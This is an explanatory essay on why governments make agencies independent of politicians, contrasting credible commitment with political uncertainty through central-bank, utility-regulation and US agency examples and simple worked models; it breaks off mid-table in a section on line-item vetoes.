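# Credible commitment and political uncertainty as explanations for insulating agencies

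## What it means to insulate an agency, and two reasons for doing it

An agency is insulated when legal or organisational features make it harder for elected politicians to direct it. Central banks have a good deal of insulation, and so do many regulators of telecoms, electricity, financial markets and medicines. The politicians who write an agency's founding law could keep the power to give it orders, as they do with ordinary government departments. Political scientists offer two main explanations for why they sometimes give up that power: a government wants to stop itself from giving in to a temptation it foresees, or it wants to protect a policy from rivals who may later take office.

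The Bank of England is a well-known case. Before May 1997, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, nobody had ever doubted that the elected government controlled the Bank. On 6 May, Gordon Brown announced that the Bank would set interest rates. He had become Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister) four days earlier, in a government with a landslide majority. Under the plan that the Bank of England (1997) described, a committee of nine would decide by vote, and a Treasury official could attend and speak but not vote. The government would still choose the inflation target, and in extreme circumstances, with Parliament's approval, it could instruct the Bank for a limited period.

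Brown told Parliament two weeks later that the aim was to make decisions on monetary policy "free from short-term political manipulation". Kenneth Clarke, the previous Chancellor, pointed out that until February Brown had said the Bank would first have to build up a good track record, and asked what had changed (Hansard 1997). The question was fair, because a new minister with a huge majority had just given up one of the strongest tools of economic policy.

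### The instruments

American lawyers often treat one rule, protection from dismissal, as the core of independence. Selin (2013), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, took a wider view and coded 50 structural features of 321 US federal agencies. Some of these features limit who may run an agency, and others limit politicians' power to review what it decides. The main instruments are these:

- Fixed and staggered terms: members serve a set number of years and their terms end at different times, so no politician can replace the whole board at once.
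- For-cause protection: officials may lose their posts only for stated reasons such as misconduct or neglect of duty, and not over policy.
- Partisan balance: the law caps the number of members from any one party. On the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board the cap is three.
- Shared appointment: no single politician picks the members. A president may nominate and a senate confirm, for example.
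- Own budget: the body collects its own money, often as fees from the industry it regulates, and does not depend on a yearly vote of funds.
- No override: nobody except a court can reverse the body's decisions.

Many bodies combine several of these. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms for staggered seven-year terms. They also had for-cause protection until 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the President's power to remove members of such agencies, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports. The majority explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's protection, according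 to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. In a separate, narrow ruling, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve director whom President Trump had fired, because the administration had not let her argue her case, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* explains. American proposals that rely on for-cause protection now have a much weaker legal basis than they did when Selin wrote.

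Insulation is a matter of degree. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in 17 European countries on a scale from 0 to 1. On dismissal, for instance, a regulator gets 0 if whoever appointed its head can dismiss that person at will, 0.67 if dismissal is possible only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 1 if dismissal is impossible. The most insulated regulator scored 0.83 overall, and about a fifth scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself.

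### Why the usual theory of delegation does not predict this

Political scientists tend to analyse delegation with a model from economics, in which a principal (here a legislature, a president or a cabinet) hands a task to an agent (here a public body). The agent knows more about the work than the principal does and may want something different, so it may slack or pursue a policy of its own. The principal can guard against this beforehand by choosing the agent and laying down procedures, and afterwards by monitoring results, cutting the budget, reversing decisions or dismissing people. Berry and Gersen, in *Agency Design and Political Control*, describe a long line of American research on the first kind of control, including how legislators stack the deck with procedures that favour the interests behind the original bargain. A more direct method is to pack an agency's upper ranks with political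 appointees.

This model implies the ally principle, a rule of thumb that politicians delegate to agents who share their aims. It also implies that a politician who has little say over the choice of agent or its instructions should supervise the agent more closely afterwards. Insulation goes against both ideas, as *The Same, But Different* (Gilardi 2007) points out. Politicians who set up independent central banks and regulators deliberately remove controls that would otherwise exist almost by default.

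Politicians' lack of expertise explains why they delegate, but not why they make an agency independent, because a minister can employ experts, listen to them and keep the last word. In Britain before 1997, the Chancellor met the Governor of the Bank every month, heard the Bank's advice and then decided. Clarke boasted to Parliament that two years earlier the Bank had been wrong and the Chancellor right. Brown therefore did not need the reform to get access to the Bank's economists. Gilardi concludes in the 2005 article that what needs explaining is why politicians give powers to an independent agent when a dependent one could supply the same knowledge.

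Politicians may also write strict rules when they want something other than expertise. Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of regulation, had argued that powers go to the European Commission, the EU's executive, for two separate reasons, efficiency and credibility. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European law to distinguish the two reasons and found, surprisingly, that statutory constraints on the Commission were generally associated more with credibility than with efficiency. One possible reading is that a detailed rule can itself insulate an agency, because politicians have less to gain from pressuring an agency when the law fixes what it must do. In any case, detailed rules do not show that an agency lacks independence.

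### Two fears

On the credible-commitment explanation, a government insulates an agency because it wants people to act on a promise that it knows it will be tempted to break once they have done so. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the policy that is best to announce in advance is no longer best for the government when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a government that privatises its telephone network wants private firms to invest, so it promises them favourable rules. Once the firms have laid cables, they cannot easily take their money back, and a minister may be tempted to raise their taxes or favour the old state company. Firms that expect this do not invest, which leaves both them and the government worse off. If a regulator that ministers cannot direct makes the decisions, the promise becomes a credible commitment, meaning one that others believe because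 breaking it has become difficult or damaging to the government. The same argument is made for independent central banks, since a government may be tempted to create a burst of inflation before an election.

On the political-uncertainty explanation, a government insulates an agency because it expects successors with other aims to undo its policy, as they would be entitled to do in a democracy. Even if it trusts its own future judgement completely, it has this reason to create an agency that its successors cannot easily direct. The political scientist Terry Moe did most to develop this argument. Gilardi quotes Vogel's 1996 history of British telecoms reform, according to which Conservative leaders under Margaret Thatcher favoured independent regulators partly because the Labour party could not easily capture them.

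Insulating an agency limits the government that does it and the governments that follow. Gilardi calls these two effects self-binding and binding others. A government that distrusts its own future decisions wants self-binding. For a government worried about rivals, self-binding is a drawback, and insulation is worthwhile only if it expects to be out of office for a long time after it loses. A party that returns to office after two years will spend most of its time constrained by the insulation it created.

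Some agencies were probably insulated for neither reason. Legislators may delegate to an autonomous agency so that they can blame it for unpopular results, a possibility that de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, takes from earlier work on Congress. Governments also copy each other. Gilardi found that West European countries influenced one another's decisions to create independent regulators. Blame avoidance and imitation are worth ruling out before applying either main explanation to a case.

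### What the law can and cannot settle

Insulation usually rests on a statute, which a later majority can repeal. Repeal is harder when there are more veto players, meaning the people, parties or chambers who must all agree before the law can change. In the data that Gilardi uses in the 2007 article, the United Kingdom has one veto player and Switzerland, the highest of the 17 countries, has almost four. Scholars disagree about whether having many veto players strengthens or weakens the case for insulation. It makes insulation hard to withdraw, and therefore worth having. But it also makes policy hard to change, so there may be less need to insulate it.

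An agency's formal independence, as written in statutes, can also differ from its independence in practice. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not veto agency decisions without passing a new law. Selin notes that hundreds of provisions for such vetoes remained in the US Code three decades later, and that agencies generally treated them as valid to avoid quarrels with congressional committees. Those agencies therefore had less freedom in practice than in law. Independence in practice can also shift with politics. Susanne Lohmann's research, summarised by Gilardi, found that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was more sensitive to political pressure when the veto players' preferences were closer together, because they could then more plausibly threaten to revoke its independence.

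Formal independence is the better evidence of why politicians insulated a body, because it is the part they chose. It is much weaker evidence of the results. Berry and Gersen found hardly any earlier empirical work linking an agency's structure to its responsiveness, partly because it is hard to compare outputs as different as a clean-air rule and a blocked merger. They instead studied federal spending, since many agencies hand out money. Their data cover roughly $25 trillion of spending between 1984 and 2007, broken down by agency and congressional district. The extent to which political appointees filled an agency's senior posts affected how closely its spending followed politics. This is good evidence that staffing matters, but it reveals little about the other instruments.

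### Why the motive matters when judging a proposal

Which appointees a government should choose depends on which of the two fears it has. If it is worried about its own temptation, it should appoint someone who does not share it, which is why economists have recommended central bankers who are more averse to inflation than the government is. A government worried about rivals should instead appoint people who agree with it and will continue its policies after it leaves office. The statute can't distinguish the two cases, because long terms and protection from dismissal look the same in both, so the first appointments can be better evidence of the government's motive.

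Mandates should also differ between the two cases. A promise works only if outsiders can check it, which is easy when the mandate is short and the target is public. In 1997 the British target was 2.5 per cent inflation, and the Governor had to write an open letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point in either direction. A coalition guarding against rivals has more reason to write its policy into detailed rules and complicated procedures. De Figueiredo quotes Moe's warning that the resulting structures look strange by almost any reasonable standard of effective organisation. Their clumsiness may be deliberate, but an observer who assumes they were designed for good administration will mistake it for incompetence.

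The two reasons also differ in timing. A government may need others to believe its promises at any time, even in its first week with a large majority. Protection against rivals makes most sense for a government that can legislate now but expects to lose that power soon. Brown's announcement looks more like self-binding on this test, although one date and a minister's own account of the reasons are weak evidence. Berry and Gersen observe that American politicians settle most questions of an agency's structure when they create it. A mistake about motive at that stage may therefore be hard to correct.

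Proposals to insulate bodies that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same issues. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. A safety restraint is a rule that delays, limits or stops the training or release of an AI system because of its risks. A state-run AGI project is a programme to develop AGI that a government owns or directs.

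To judge a proposal to insulate an agency, one can first ask what the government will be tempted to do later that it now wants to rule out, and who has to believe that it won't. The next question is how likely its rivals are to take power and keep it. If credible commitment and political uncertainty both seem to explain the proposal, one can look for facts on which the two explanations differ. Central banks and other regulators are good cases to practise on because there is a record to check the answers against. Whether the insulation would last is a separate question from why anyone wants it, and depends on veto players and, in the United States, on the rulings of June 2026. After these cases, one can turn to AI safety rules and then to a state-run AGI project, where there is far less experience to go on.

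## How to tell whether a government is binding itself

Suppose a river floods so often that a country would be better off if nobody lived beside it, and the government announces that it will not build levees there. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained that people build houses on the flood plain anyway because they correctly expect the government to protect the houses once they are standing.

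In an example with invented numbers, living by the river is worth 3 to the settlers, levees would cost taxpayers 5, and floods would do 8 worth of damage to unprotected houses. With no houses, the country's total is 0. With houses and levees it is 3 − 5 = −2, and with houses and no levees it is 3 − 8 = −5. The best plan beforehand is therefore to have neither houses nor levees, but once the houses exist, the government does better to pay for levees. The settlers can predict this, so they build, and the country ends up at −2.

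The problem is that the government decides about levees after people have decided where to live, when it can no longer influence that choice. This problem arises even if the government weighs all the future consequences of each decision. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where there are no political rivals to fear.

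Insulating an agency is only one remedy. Kydland and Prescott noted that a law against building on the flood plain would also work. Patents are another remedy. Once an invention exists, it would be most efficient to let everyone copy it, but few people would propose this because it would obviously discourage future inventors.

### Why a promise of zero inflation fails

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the inflation problem in a form that one can work through by hand. With one of their constants set to 1, society's loss in a given year is

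L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation in per cent, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and b is the value of each point of surprise inflation. The first term is the cost of inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of inflation that people did not expect.

Surprise inflation has two benefits. If prices rise faster than workers expected, their labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more of them. Inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon calculated that, with US public debt at around $1 trillion in 1981, an extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, roughly what the Federal Reserve's creation of money brought in in a year.

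Once people have agreed their wages, πᵉ is fixed. Raising inflation slightly then adds π to the loss for each extra point and takes b away, so the government keeps going until π = b. It does this whatever people expected. With b = 5, the possible losses are as follows, where a negative loss is a gain:

| | Government delivers 0% | Government delivers 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People expected 0% | 0 | −12.5 |
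| People expected 5% | 25 | 12.5 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation and the government keeps it, the loss is 0. But the government can do better by breaking it, because 5% inflation then adds 12.5 to the loss and the surprise subtracts 25. People know this, so they don't believe the promise. They expect 5% inflation and get it, and society loses 12.5 without gaining any jobs.

A government that cares more about unemployment gets a worse outcome. If b rises to 6, inflation rises to 6% and the loss to 18, but unemployment does not change. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different model and attributes the result entirely to the lack of commitment.

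The loss of 25 in the table occurs when a government keeps its promise although nobody believed it would. Firms lay people off because wages have risen in expectation of 5% inflation while prices have stayed the same. A government that has only good intentions can therefore do harm, at least until people believe it.

A government might try to earn that belief through its reputation. In Barro and Gordon's version, people who have been fooled expect high inflation for one year and then trust the government again. By breaking a promise of zero inflation, the government gains 12.5 now and loses 12.5 next year. If it values next year at 90% of this one, the future loss is worth only 11.25 to it today, so it would still break the promise. It could keep a promise of somewhat higher inflation, because it would gain less by breaking it. The lowest inflation rate people would believe is about 0.26%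 at that valuation, and about 1.7% if the government values next year at only half of this one.

A government that expects to stay in office for a long time has reason to protect its reputation, so it may need little insulation to be believed. One that expects to lose office soon has less reason to do so and may need more insulation. This makes the two explanations harder to tell apart, because a high risk of losing power can give a government more reason to bind itself as well as others.

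### What a stricter banker costs

If the government hands the decision to a central banker who places less value on surprise inflation, with b = 1, people expect 1% inflation and get it. Society's loss, still measured with b = 5, is 0.5, compared with 12.5 when the government decides. A banker with b = 0 would deliver zero inflation and no loss, which seems to imply that the strictest candidate should always get the job.

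Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society does best with a central banker who puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A banker who cares too little about employment responds too little to economic shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil.

A small extension of the example illustrates his result. Suppose b is 2 in good years and 8 in bad ones, when extra jobs are worth more, so the average is still 5. People agree their wages before they know which kind of year it will be, but whoever sets inflation finds out before acting.

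| Who decides | Inflation when b = 2 | Inflation when b = 8 | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2% | 8% | 8 |
| Banker who never responds | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Banker with one-fifth of society's b | 0.4% | 1.6% | −1.12 |
| Ideal promise, if people believed it | −3% | 3% | −4.5 |

The moderately strict banker now does better than the one who never responds, because a little extra inflation in bad years is worth having. The best such banker has about 26% of society's concern for surprise inflation. If the shocks are larger, with b at 1 or 9, this rises to 39%. But even the best strict banker falls well short of the ideal promise, under which policy responds fully to shocks and inflation still averages zero.

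One way later economists proposed to close this gap was a contract that penalises the banker for inflation. In the example, a penalty of 5 for each point leads a banker who otherwise shares society's aims to choose −3% and 3%. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that giving the bank an inflation target below the rate that is best for society has the same outcome, at least where high unemployment in one year does not carry over into the next. An agent's aims can therefore differ from the government's because of the job description as well as the person, so anyone judging a case should look at both.

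### Building a power station on a promise

Kydland and Prescott suspected in 1977 that companies were not investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls. Taxing away the oil companies' "excessive" profits, as some people wanted, would also affect future decisions, even though its supporters were right that it would not affect past ones. The Royal Swedish Academy describes an extreme case in which a government that needs a lot of revenue and cannot commit itself taxes all income from existing capital at 100%. Nobody saves, because everyone foresees the tax.

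Gilardi recounts how Levy and Spiller, and Majone, applied the argument to utilities. Suppose a power station costs 100 to build and 50 to run over its lifetime. The government promises prices that will bring in 160, which leaves the company a profit of 10. Customers value the electricity at 200, so they gain 40. Once the station is built, the company will keep running it as long as revenue exceeds the running cost of 50. If the government then cuts prices so that revenue is only 60, customers gain another 100. The company loses 90 on the whole project, but it would lose 100 if it shut the station down. An investor who expects this won't build, and customers lose the 40 they would have gained.

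A government in this position needs a regulator who will treat investors more favourably than the government will want to. Montagnes and Wolton (2017), in *Rule versus Discretion*, analysed a related problem, in which a firm must decide whether to enter a market before anyone knows how much harm its product will do. A fixed rule can attract more investment than case-by-case regulation if the firm is unsure whether it will face any regulation at all. Even then, the government generally does better by delegating to an official who gives more weight to profits than it does. If the harm turns out to be large, that official will regulate more lightly than the government would like.

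Montagnes and Wolton also found that uncertainty about regulation does not always deter investment. If a firm knows it will be regulated but not how much, a flexible regulator who shares the government's views can sometimes be better for investment than a fixed rule. An industry's complaint about uncertainty is therefore weak evidence of a commitment problem.

When a government appoints a regulator friendly to business, the industry may have captured it, or it may be making a commitment to investors. Timing can help distinguish the two. The appointment may be a commitment if the government is still trying to attract investment, but it needs some other explanation if the plants are already built and the government wants no more of them.

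### Four checks

These examples have enough in common to yield a set of checks for any claim that a government is binding itself.

1. Would the same people, with the same aims and the same information, want to change course once others had acted? The reversal has to be predictable. A government that changes its mind because it has learned something new doesn't have this problem, and neither does one that merely expects to lose an election.
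2. Who has to believe the promise, and what would they do differently if they didn't? In the examples these people are house builders, workers agreeing wages, and investors in power stations. It should be possible to name them and the decision they face.
3. Is the agent free of the temptation, and out of the government's reach? Both matter. A central banker with complete protection from dismissal who shares the government's b = 5 will deliver 5% inflation, exactly as the government would have.
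4. Would taking the power back cost the government more than it would gain? In the inflation example, overriding a banker whom people trust to deliver zero is worth 12.5 to the government. Overriding the banker with b = 1 is worth 8, because people already expect some inflation.

A government might set up an independent parks agency because the opposition wants to allow mining. The government does not expect to want mines itself, and nobody has to make an irreversible decision based on its promise. The proposal may still be sensible, but it fails the first two checks, so credible commitment is a poor explanation for it.

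Self-binding could pass the first check and fail the second if the government makes no promise to anyone. The Royal Swedish Academy distinguishes Kydland and Prescott's problem from an older one in the study of saving, in which people's preferences change over time. A government might similarly expect to panic in a crisis, and want to restrain itself even if no investor or worker is watching. This kind of self-binding is also harder to verify, because no outside behaviour, such as low investment, would show that people distrust the government.

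### Does delegation only move the problem?

The fourth check comes from an objection by the economist Bennett McCallum. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he argued that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the motive for breaking promises. A government tempted to inflate will be tempted to ignore or rewrite the contract for the same reason. If no absolute commitment is possible, it makes little difference whether one considers the central bank alone or together with the government.

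*Deus ex machina* (Bilbiie 2006) went further and argued that such a government would not write the right contract. It has the same incentives when it designs the contract as when it sets inflation, so it would choose a contract that leads back to the inflation everyone expected. In Bilbiie's models, making the contract costly to change only postpones the problem, unless the government is infinitely averse to changing it.

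Other economists replied that a government does lose something by taking power back, and that this loss matters. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, considered a government that incurs a loss if it sacks its central banker and appoints another. They found that delegation then lets a wider range of economies sustain zero inflation. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, explained that such losses might come from political institutions, which can slow down a renegotiation, reduce what the government gains from it, or prevent it altogether.

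The inflation example suggests that what matters is how much it costs the government to override the banker. If the cost is more than 12.5, even a promise of zero inflation is safe. If it is only 2, the government will override any banker who would deliver less than 3% inflation, so delegation can at best achieve 3% inflation and a loss of 4.5, which is well below 12.5 but well above zero.

McCallum seems right that handing over a power is not in itself a commitment. Bilbiie's stronger claim is most persuasive for a contract that the government can redesign whenever it likes, and less so for a founding statute, which a government may write before investors or workers have made their decisions, when it still wants to be believed. Bilbiie took the result as a reason to rely more on central bank independence and reputation, and less on cleverly designed contracts and targets.

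A delay before a change in the law takes effect can also help bind a government. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. For wages, a delay that long would remove most of the temptation, because the government gains only by surprising workers. Workers who see the law changing will ask for higher wages before the new policy arrives, and the government will end up with the loss of 12.5 it was trying to escape. But two years' notice is little help to the owner of a power station facing a price cut, because the plant will last for decades, or to someone holding a long-term government bond that doesn't adjust for inflation. A law that takes two years to repeal might therefore protect interest-rate policy quite well but electricity prices rather poorly.

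### Can central bankers simply decline to inflate?

McCallum's other objection was that central banks need not give in to temptation even if nothing binds them. A bank can respond to recessions and still keep average inflation low, since the two are separate choices. A sensible banker could therefore behave as in the bottom row of the table above. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, took a similar view. According to Bilbiie, Blinder argued in 1997 that policymakers do not try to push output above its natural level, so the supposed bias towards inflation is not a problem. In *Monetary Policy Today*, Blinder (2006) considered the debate over, but allowed that others might disagree.

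If Blinder is right about policymakers' aims, then b is close to zero and the first check fails. His view deserves weight because he took part in these decisions at the Federal Reserve. But central bankers hold power that governments have already delegated. If they feel no temptation to inflate, that may be because governments chose people who don't, as the theory recommends. Explaining why governments gave up power over monetary policy requires knowing what elected politicians would have done with it.

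Another reply, from Bilbiie, is that commitment has benefits even when nobody wants to push output too high. In several standard models, a policymaker who cannot commit reacts to shocks by stabilising output too much and inflation too little. This is still a reason for commitment, but a subtler one than preventing the pre-election booms that politicians and journalists usually have in mind.

The temptation to inflate can also return if a central banker's aims change, even for respectable reasons. Blinder wondered why a central bank should treat unusually low unemployment as bad, and asked whether America had suffered when its rate fell to 3.9% in the late 1990s. He reported a possible answer from the economist Alex Cukierman, that the bias towards inflation returns if the bank penalises high unemployment but not low.

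Some theorists still think the problem is large. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac, Rogoff and colleagues calculated that welfare is much lower without commitment than under inflation targeting. But they assumed a policymaker who feels the temptation, so their result cannot settle the disagreement with Blinder. It is probably safest to check for the temptation in each case by looking at what politicians did when they had control.

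### When advice is enough

Even a government with a real temptation may not need to give up its power. Ludema and Olofsgård (2006), in *Delegation versus Communication in the Organization of Government*, studied a government that is too generous to firms. A firm can invest in a project that pays only if the government protects it with a subsidy or tariff. The government would like to be strict before the firm invests, but afterwards it is unwilling to let the project fail. The firm and a public agency know what the protection would cost the public, but the government does not.

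In a simplified example, the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Before the firm invests, the government wants to pay at most 0.6, but once the firm has invested, it is willing to pay up to 0.7. It could delegate the decision to an agency whose limit is 0.6, or keep the decision and ask that agency whether the cost is above 0.6. If the agency says yes, the government's best guess is 0.8, the middle of the remaining range. That is above its limit of 0.7, so it refuses to pay, even though the stricter agency only advised it and had no power over the decision.

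The method fails when the temptation is more severe. Suppose the government's limit beforehand is 0.3 and the adviser has the same limit. If the adviser reports that the cost is above 0.3, the government estimates it at 0.65, which is still below 0.7, so it pays. Only delegation would hold it to 0.3. Ludema and Olofsgård found the same pattern in their full model, where well-chosen advice does as well as delegation when the time inconsistency is mild but worse when it is severe.

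They also found that advice can be strictly better than delegation when the government is unsure what political pressures it will face. If a plant closure in an important swing state turns into a national story, for instance, a government that has kept the power to decide can ignore the advice. Ludema and Olofsgård observe that governments hand monetary policy to independent central banks, while the agencies they set up for budgets tend to provide only estimates or recommendations. The US International Trade Commission advises the President on some requests for protection from imports and has the deciding say on others.

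An advisory body can therefore be a form of self-binding, even though it scores poorly on most measures of formal independence. But the adviser has to know something that the government cannot easily find out. Interest rates in Britain before 1997 were a doubtful case, because the Chancellor had the Treasury's economists as well as the Bank of England's advice, and was proud of having overruled the Bank. If a government depends on its adviser for facts and the temptation it faces is mild, a strict adviser would be enough, so self-binding alone does not explain a proposal to give up the power completely.

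## How to tell whether a coalition is guarding against rivals

A government that makes its parks agency independent because the opposition wants mines is worried about who may replace it, not about its own resolve. Nzelibe's *Partisan Conflicts over Presidential Authority* opens with an extreme version of this view: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." That is too strong, since a government that needs investors to trust it has good reason to bind itself, but it is close to how Terry Moe explained the odd design of American agencies in two essays from 1989 and 1990.

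### Winning an agency without owning it

Moe started with interest groups, such as unions, environmentalists and manufacturers, because he thought legislators mostly supply the structures that organised groups ask for. A group that wins a political fight and gets its agency does not own it the way a company owns a factory it has built. The agency belongs to whoever holds public authority, and opponents who win that authority owe the founders no compensation, whereas a competitor who wanted the factory would have to pay for it. In a passage that de Figueiredo quotes, Moe called these opponents the agency's temporary new "owners", who are legally free to wreck their predecessors' work.

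If the founders were sure of staying in power, they would design the agency to work well, with expert staff, room for judgement, and some means of stepping in when it went wrong. But if they lose power, their opponents inherit all of this. The new government can use the agency's wide discretion to pursue opposite policies, and it can fill the posts that the founders had kept for their friends.

The founders therefore give up some of these means of control while they can still legislate. They can write the agency's mandate and procedures into the law in detail. They can staff it with professionals, who tend to resist interference, and keep the number of political appointees small. Moe also listed limiting political oversight, placing the agency in a friendly part of the government, and giving the courts a larger role.

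Insulation also reduces the founders' own control of the agency and makes it less effective. A procedure that stops an opponent from changing the agency's course quickly will also slow the agency down when circumstances change. Moe argued that the founders accept this knowingly, because they prefer a clumsy agency that survives to an efficient one that their opponents will run.

Some evidence suggests that career staff can hold back a new administration. *Personnel is Policy* combined records of US federal rulemaking with officials' personnel files and voter registrations. Even important rules often went to career officials whose politics differed from the president's. Those rules took longer to complete, drew more negative public comments and were more likely to end up in court. This could happen without anyone planning it, but it suggests that a founder who relies on professional staff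 gets some protection and that the public waits longer for rules as a result.

Opponents also have a say in the design, because the winners usually have to compromise to pass a law. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the 1989 essay, Moe thought opponents would try to cripple the agency from the start. They ask for rights to appeal and delay, and for ways that politicians can interfere with the agency later. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates safety at work, unions obtained provisions that forced the agency to act, because they feared losing influence later. Business obtained a fragmented set of bodies. Complicated procedures can therefore come from supporters who want to protect an agency or opponents who want to weaken it, so it helps to find out who asked for each one.

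### Coalitional drift

A coalition can also lose its policy without a major change of government, because the legislators and president who agreed to it each have a reason to pressure the agency afterwards. McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, described an agency's structure and procedures as an agreement, made in advance, that limits how far each of them can later exploit the others.

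In a commentary published with McCubbins and colleagues' article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle discussed what later became known as coalitional drift, in which lawmakers who arrive after the bargain pull policy away from it. Coalitional drift differs from bureaucratic drift, which *A Race for the Regs* describes as agencies making policies other than those lawmakers wanted.

Tight control, the usual remedy for bureaucratic drift, makes coalitional drift worse. Suppose lawmakers founding an agency agree on a pollution limit of 40 units. The agency, left to itself, would choose 50, and the next set of lawmakers would prefer 70. If the founders keep tight control, they get 40 while they hold office, but their successors will use the same controls to get 70. If they make the agency independent, they get 50 throughout. Founders who expect to hold office half the time would be 15 units away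 from their bargain on average under tight control, and 10 units away with an independent agency. They should keep control only if they expect to hold office more than two-thirds of the time.

### When insulation is worth its price

The same comparison can be made without units of pollution. Suppose a policy is worth 1 a year to a group when the group controls it and 0 when a rival does. Under an insulated agency, the policy is worth q a year to the group whoever governs, where q is less than 1 because the group gives up some control and effectiveness. If the group expects to hold office a fraction p of the time, keeping control is worth p a year on average, so the group should insulate when q is greater than p.

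When q = 0.7, the group gains 0.2 a year by insulating if p = 0.5 but loses 0.2 a year if p = 0.9. The insulated body is equally good in both cases, so we can't tell whether a group will want it by looking at the body alone.

The group is already in office when it makes this choice. Suppose it has four years left in its term, during which keeping control is worth 1 a year for certain, and p is 0.5 after that. If it must insulate immediately or never, insulating loses it 1.2 over those four years and gains it 0.2 in each later year. Insulation is worthwhile only if the policy will still matter to the group more than six years after the term ends.

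If the group can choose when to insulate the agency, it does better to wait. Over twenty years, insulating immediately is worth 14 in total, while keeping control for four years and insulating just before leaving office is worth 15.2. But a group that waits may lose its majority earlier than it expected, and then it can't pass the law.

De Figueiredo worked through a repeated game between two groups and found that the groups most likely to insulate are those that hold power now but expect to be out of it for most of the future. Moe's argument might seem to predict instead that insulation is most likely where elections are closest. As an illustration, suppose each period is worth 90% of the one before, and a group's programme loses half its value when a rival's programme runs beside it. Under the model's formula, if the rival does not insulate, a group that expects to win a tenth of the time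 would sacrifice up to about 68% of its programme's value for insulation. A group that expects to win half the time would sacrifice up to about 29%, and one that expects to win nine times in ten only about 5%. When the two groups are evenly matched, both insulate if doing so sacrifices little of their programmes' value, and neither does if it sacrifices a lot.

Weak groups' programmes will look badly run, because only those programmes are hampered by insulation. Voters may then conclude that these groups deserve to be weak.

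### Who has insulated in practice

Moe's main examples were the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Their supporters had usually been shut out of power and had what Moe called a "moment in the sun". De Figueiredo objected that these cases were bound to favour the theory. They do not show what big business, which usually won, would have done in the same position.

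For example, a dominant coalition shaped early radio regulation. By the mid-1920s stations were interfering with one another's signals, and broadcasters, listeners and religious groups all wanted the government to step in. The broadcasters were well organised and had little reason to fear that anyone would take control of the new agency from them. In 1927 Congress created the Federal Radio Commission, told it to serve the public interest, and left almost everything else to its discretion. Congress also gave individual commissioners authority over licences in regional zones, which was quick but made the agency more vulnerable to a rival's appointments. The 1934 law that replaced the commission kept judicial review narrow.

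This fits de Figueiredo's argument if one counts only procedures, but less well if one counts every kind of insulation, since the 1927 law also gave radio commissioners fixed terms and capped the number from any one party.

American tariffs are an awkward case. Between 1871 and 1931 Republicans, who wanted high tariffs, controlled both houses in eighteen of thirty Congresses, and Democrats controlled both in five. Each party tended to reverse the other's tariffs when it could. In 1934 the Democrats shifted much of the control over tariffs from Congress to the President. Presidents of either party answered to the whole country and tended to favour freer trade than Congress did, so Democratic tariff cuts might survive if the Republicans regained power. De Figueiredo interprets this as an electorally weak party protecting its gains, while the Republicans had never tried to insulate theirs.

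The Democrats of 1934 can be read as guarding against rivals only if they judged their future by the previous sixty years and not by their recent landslides. They were in a strong position then, and they went on to control the House of Representatives for all but four of the next sixty years. They also moved the decision from one set of politicians to another, which protects a policy without making anyone independent.

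### The evidence from line-item vetoes

A more systematic test concerns the line-item veto, which lets a state governor strike single items from a budget without rejecting the whole. Forty-three US states have adopted it. In *Endogenous Budget Institutions And Political Insulation*, De Figueiredo (2001) asked why legislatures proposed most of these provisions even though they reduce legislatures' power.

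The suggested explanation is that fiscal conservatives adopt the veto when they have a majority but do not expect to keep it. While they control the legislature, the veto only weakens them, because they can restrain spending without a governor's help. Once they are in the minority, it restrains the liberals. Conservatives who expect to stay in power have much less use for it.

The study used state data from 1865 to 1994 and followed each legislature until its state adopted the veto. De Figueiredo recorded whether a party in each legislature had enough seats to propose a constitutional amendment and how often that party had controlled both houses in the previous three legislatures. State-level Republicans spent more than Democrats before the federal income tax began in 1913, so the study treats Democrats as the conservatives up to 1912 and Republicans afterwards.

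| Party's past record in the legislature | Chance of adoption when conservatives have enough seats | Chance of adoption when liberals have enough seats |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6% | 1% |
| Average | 3% | 1% |
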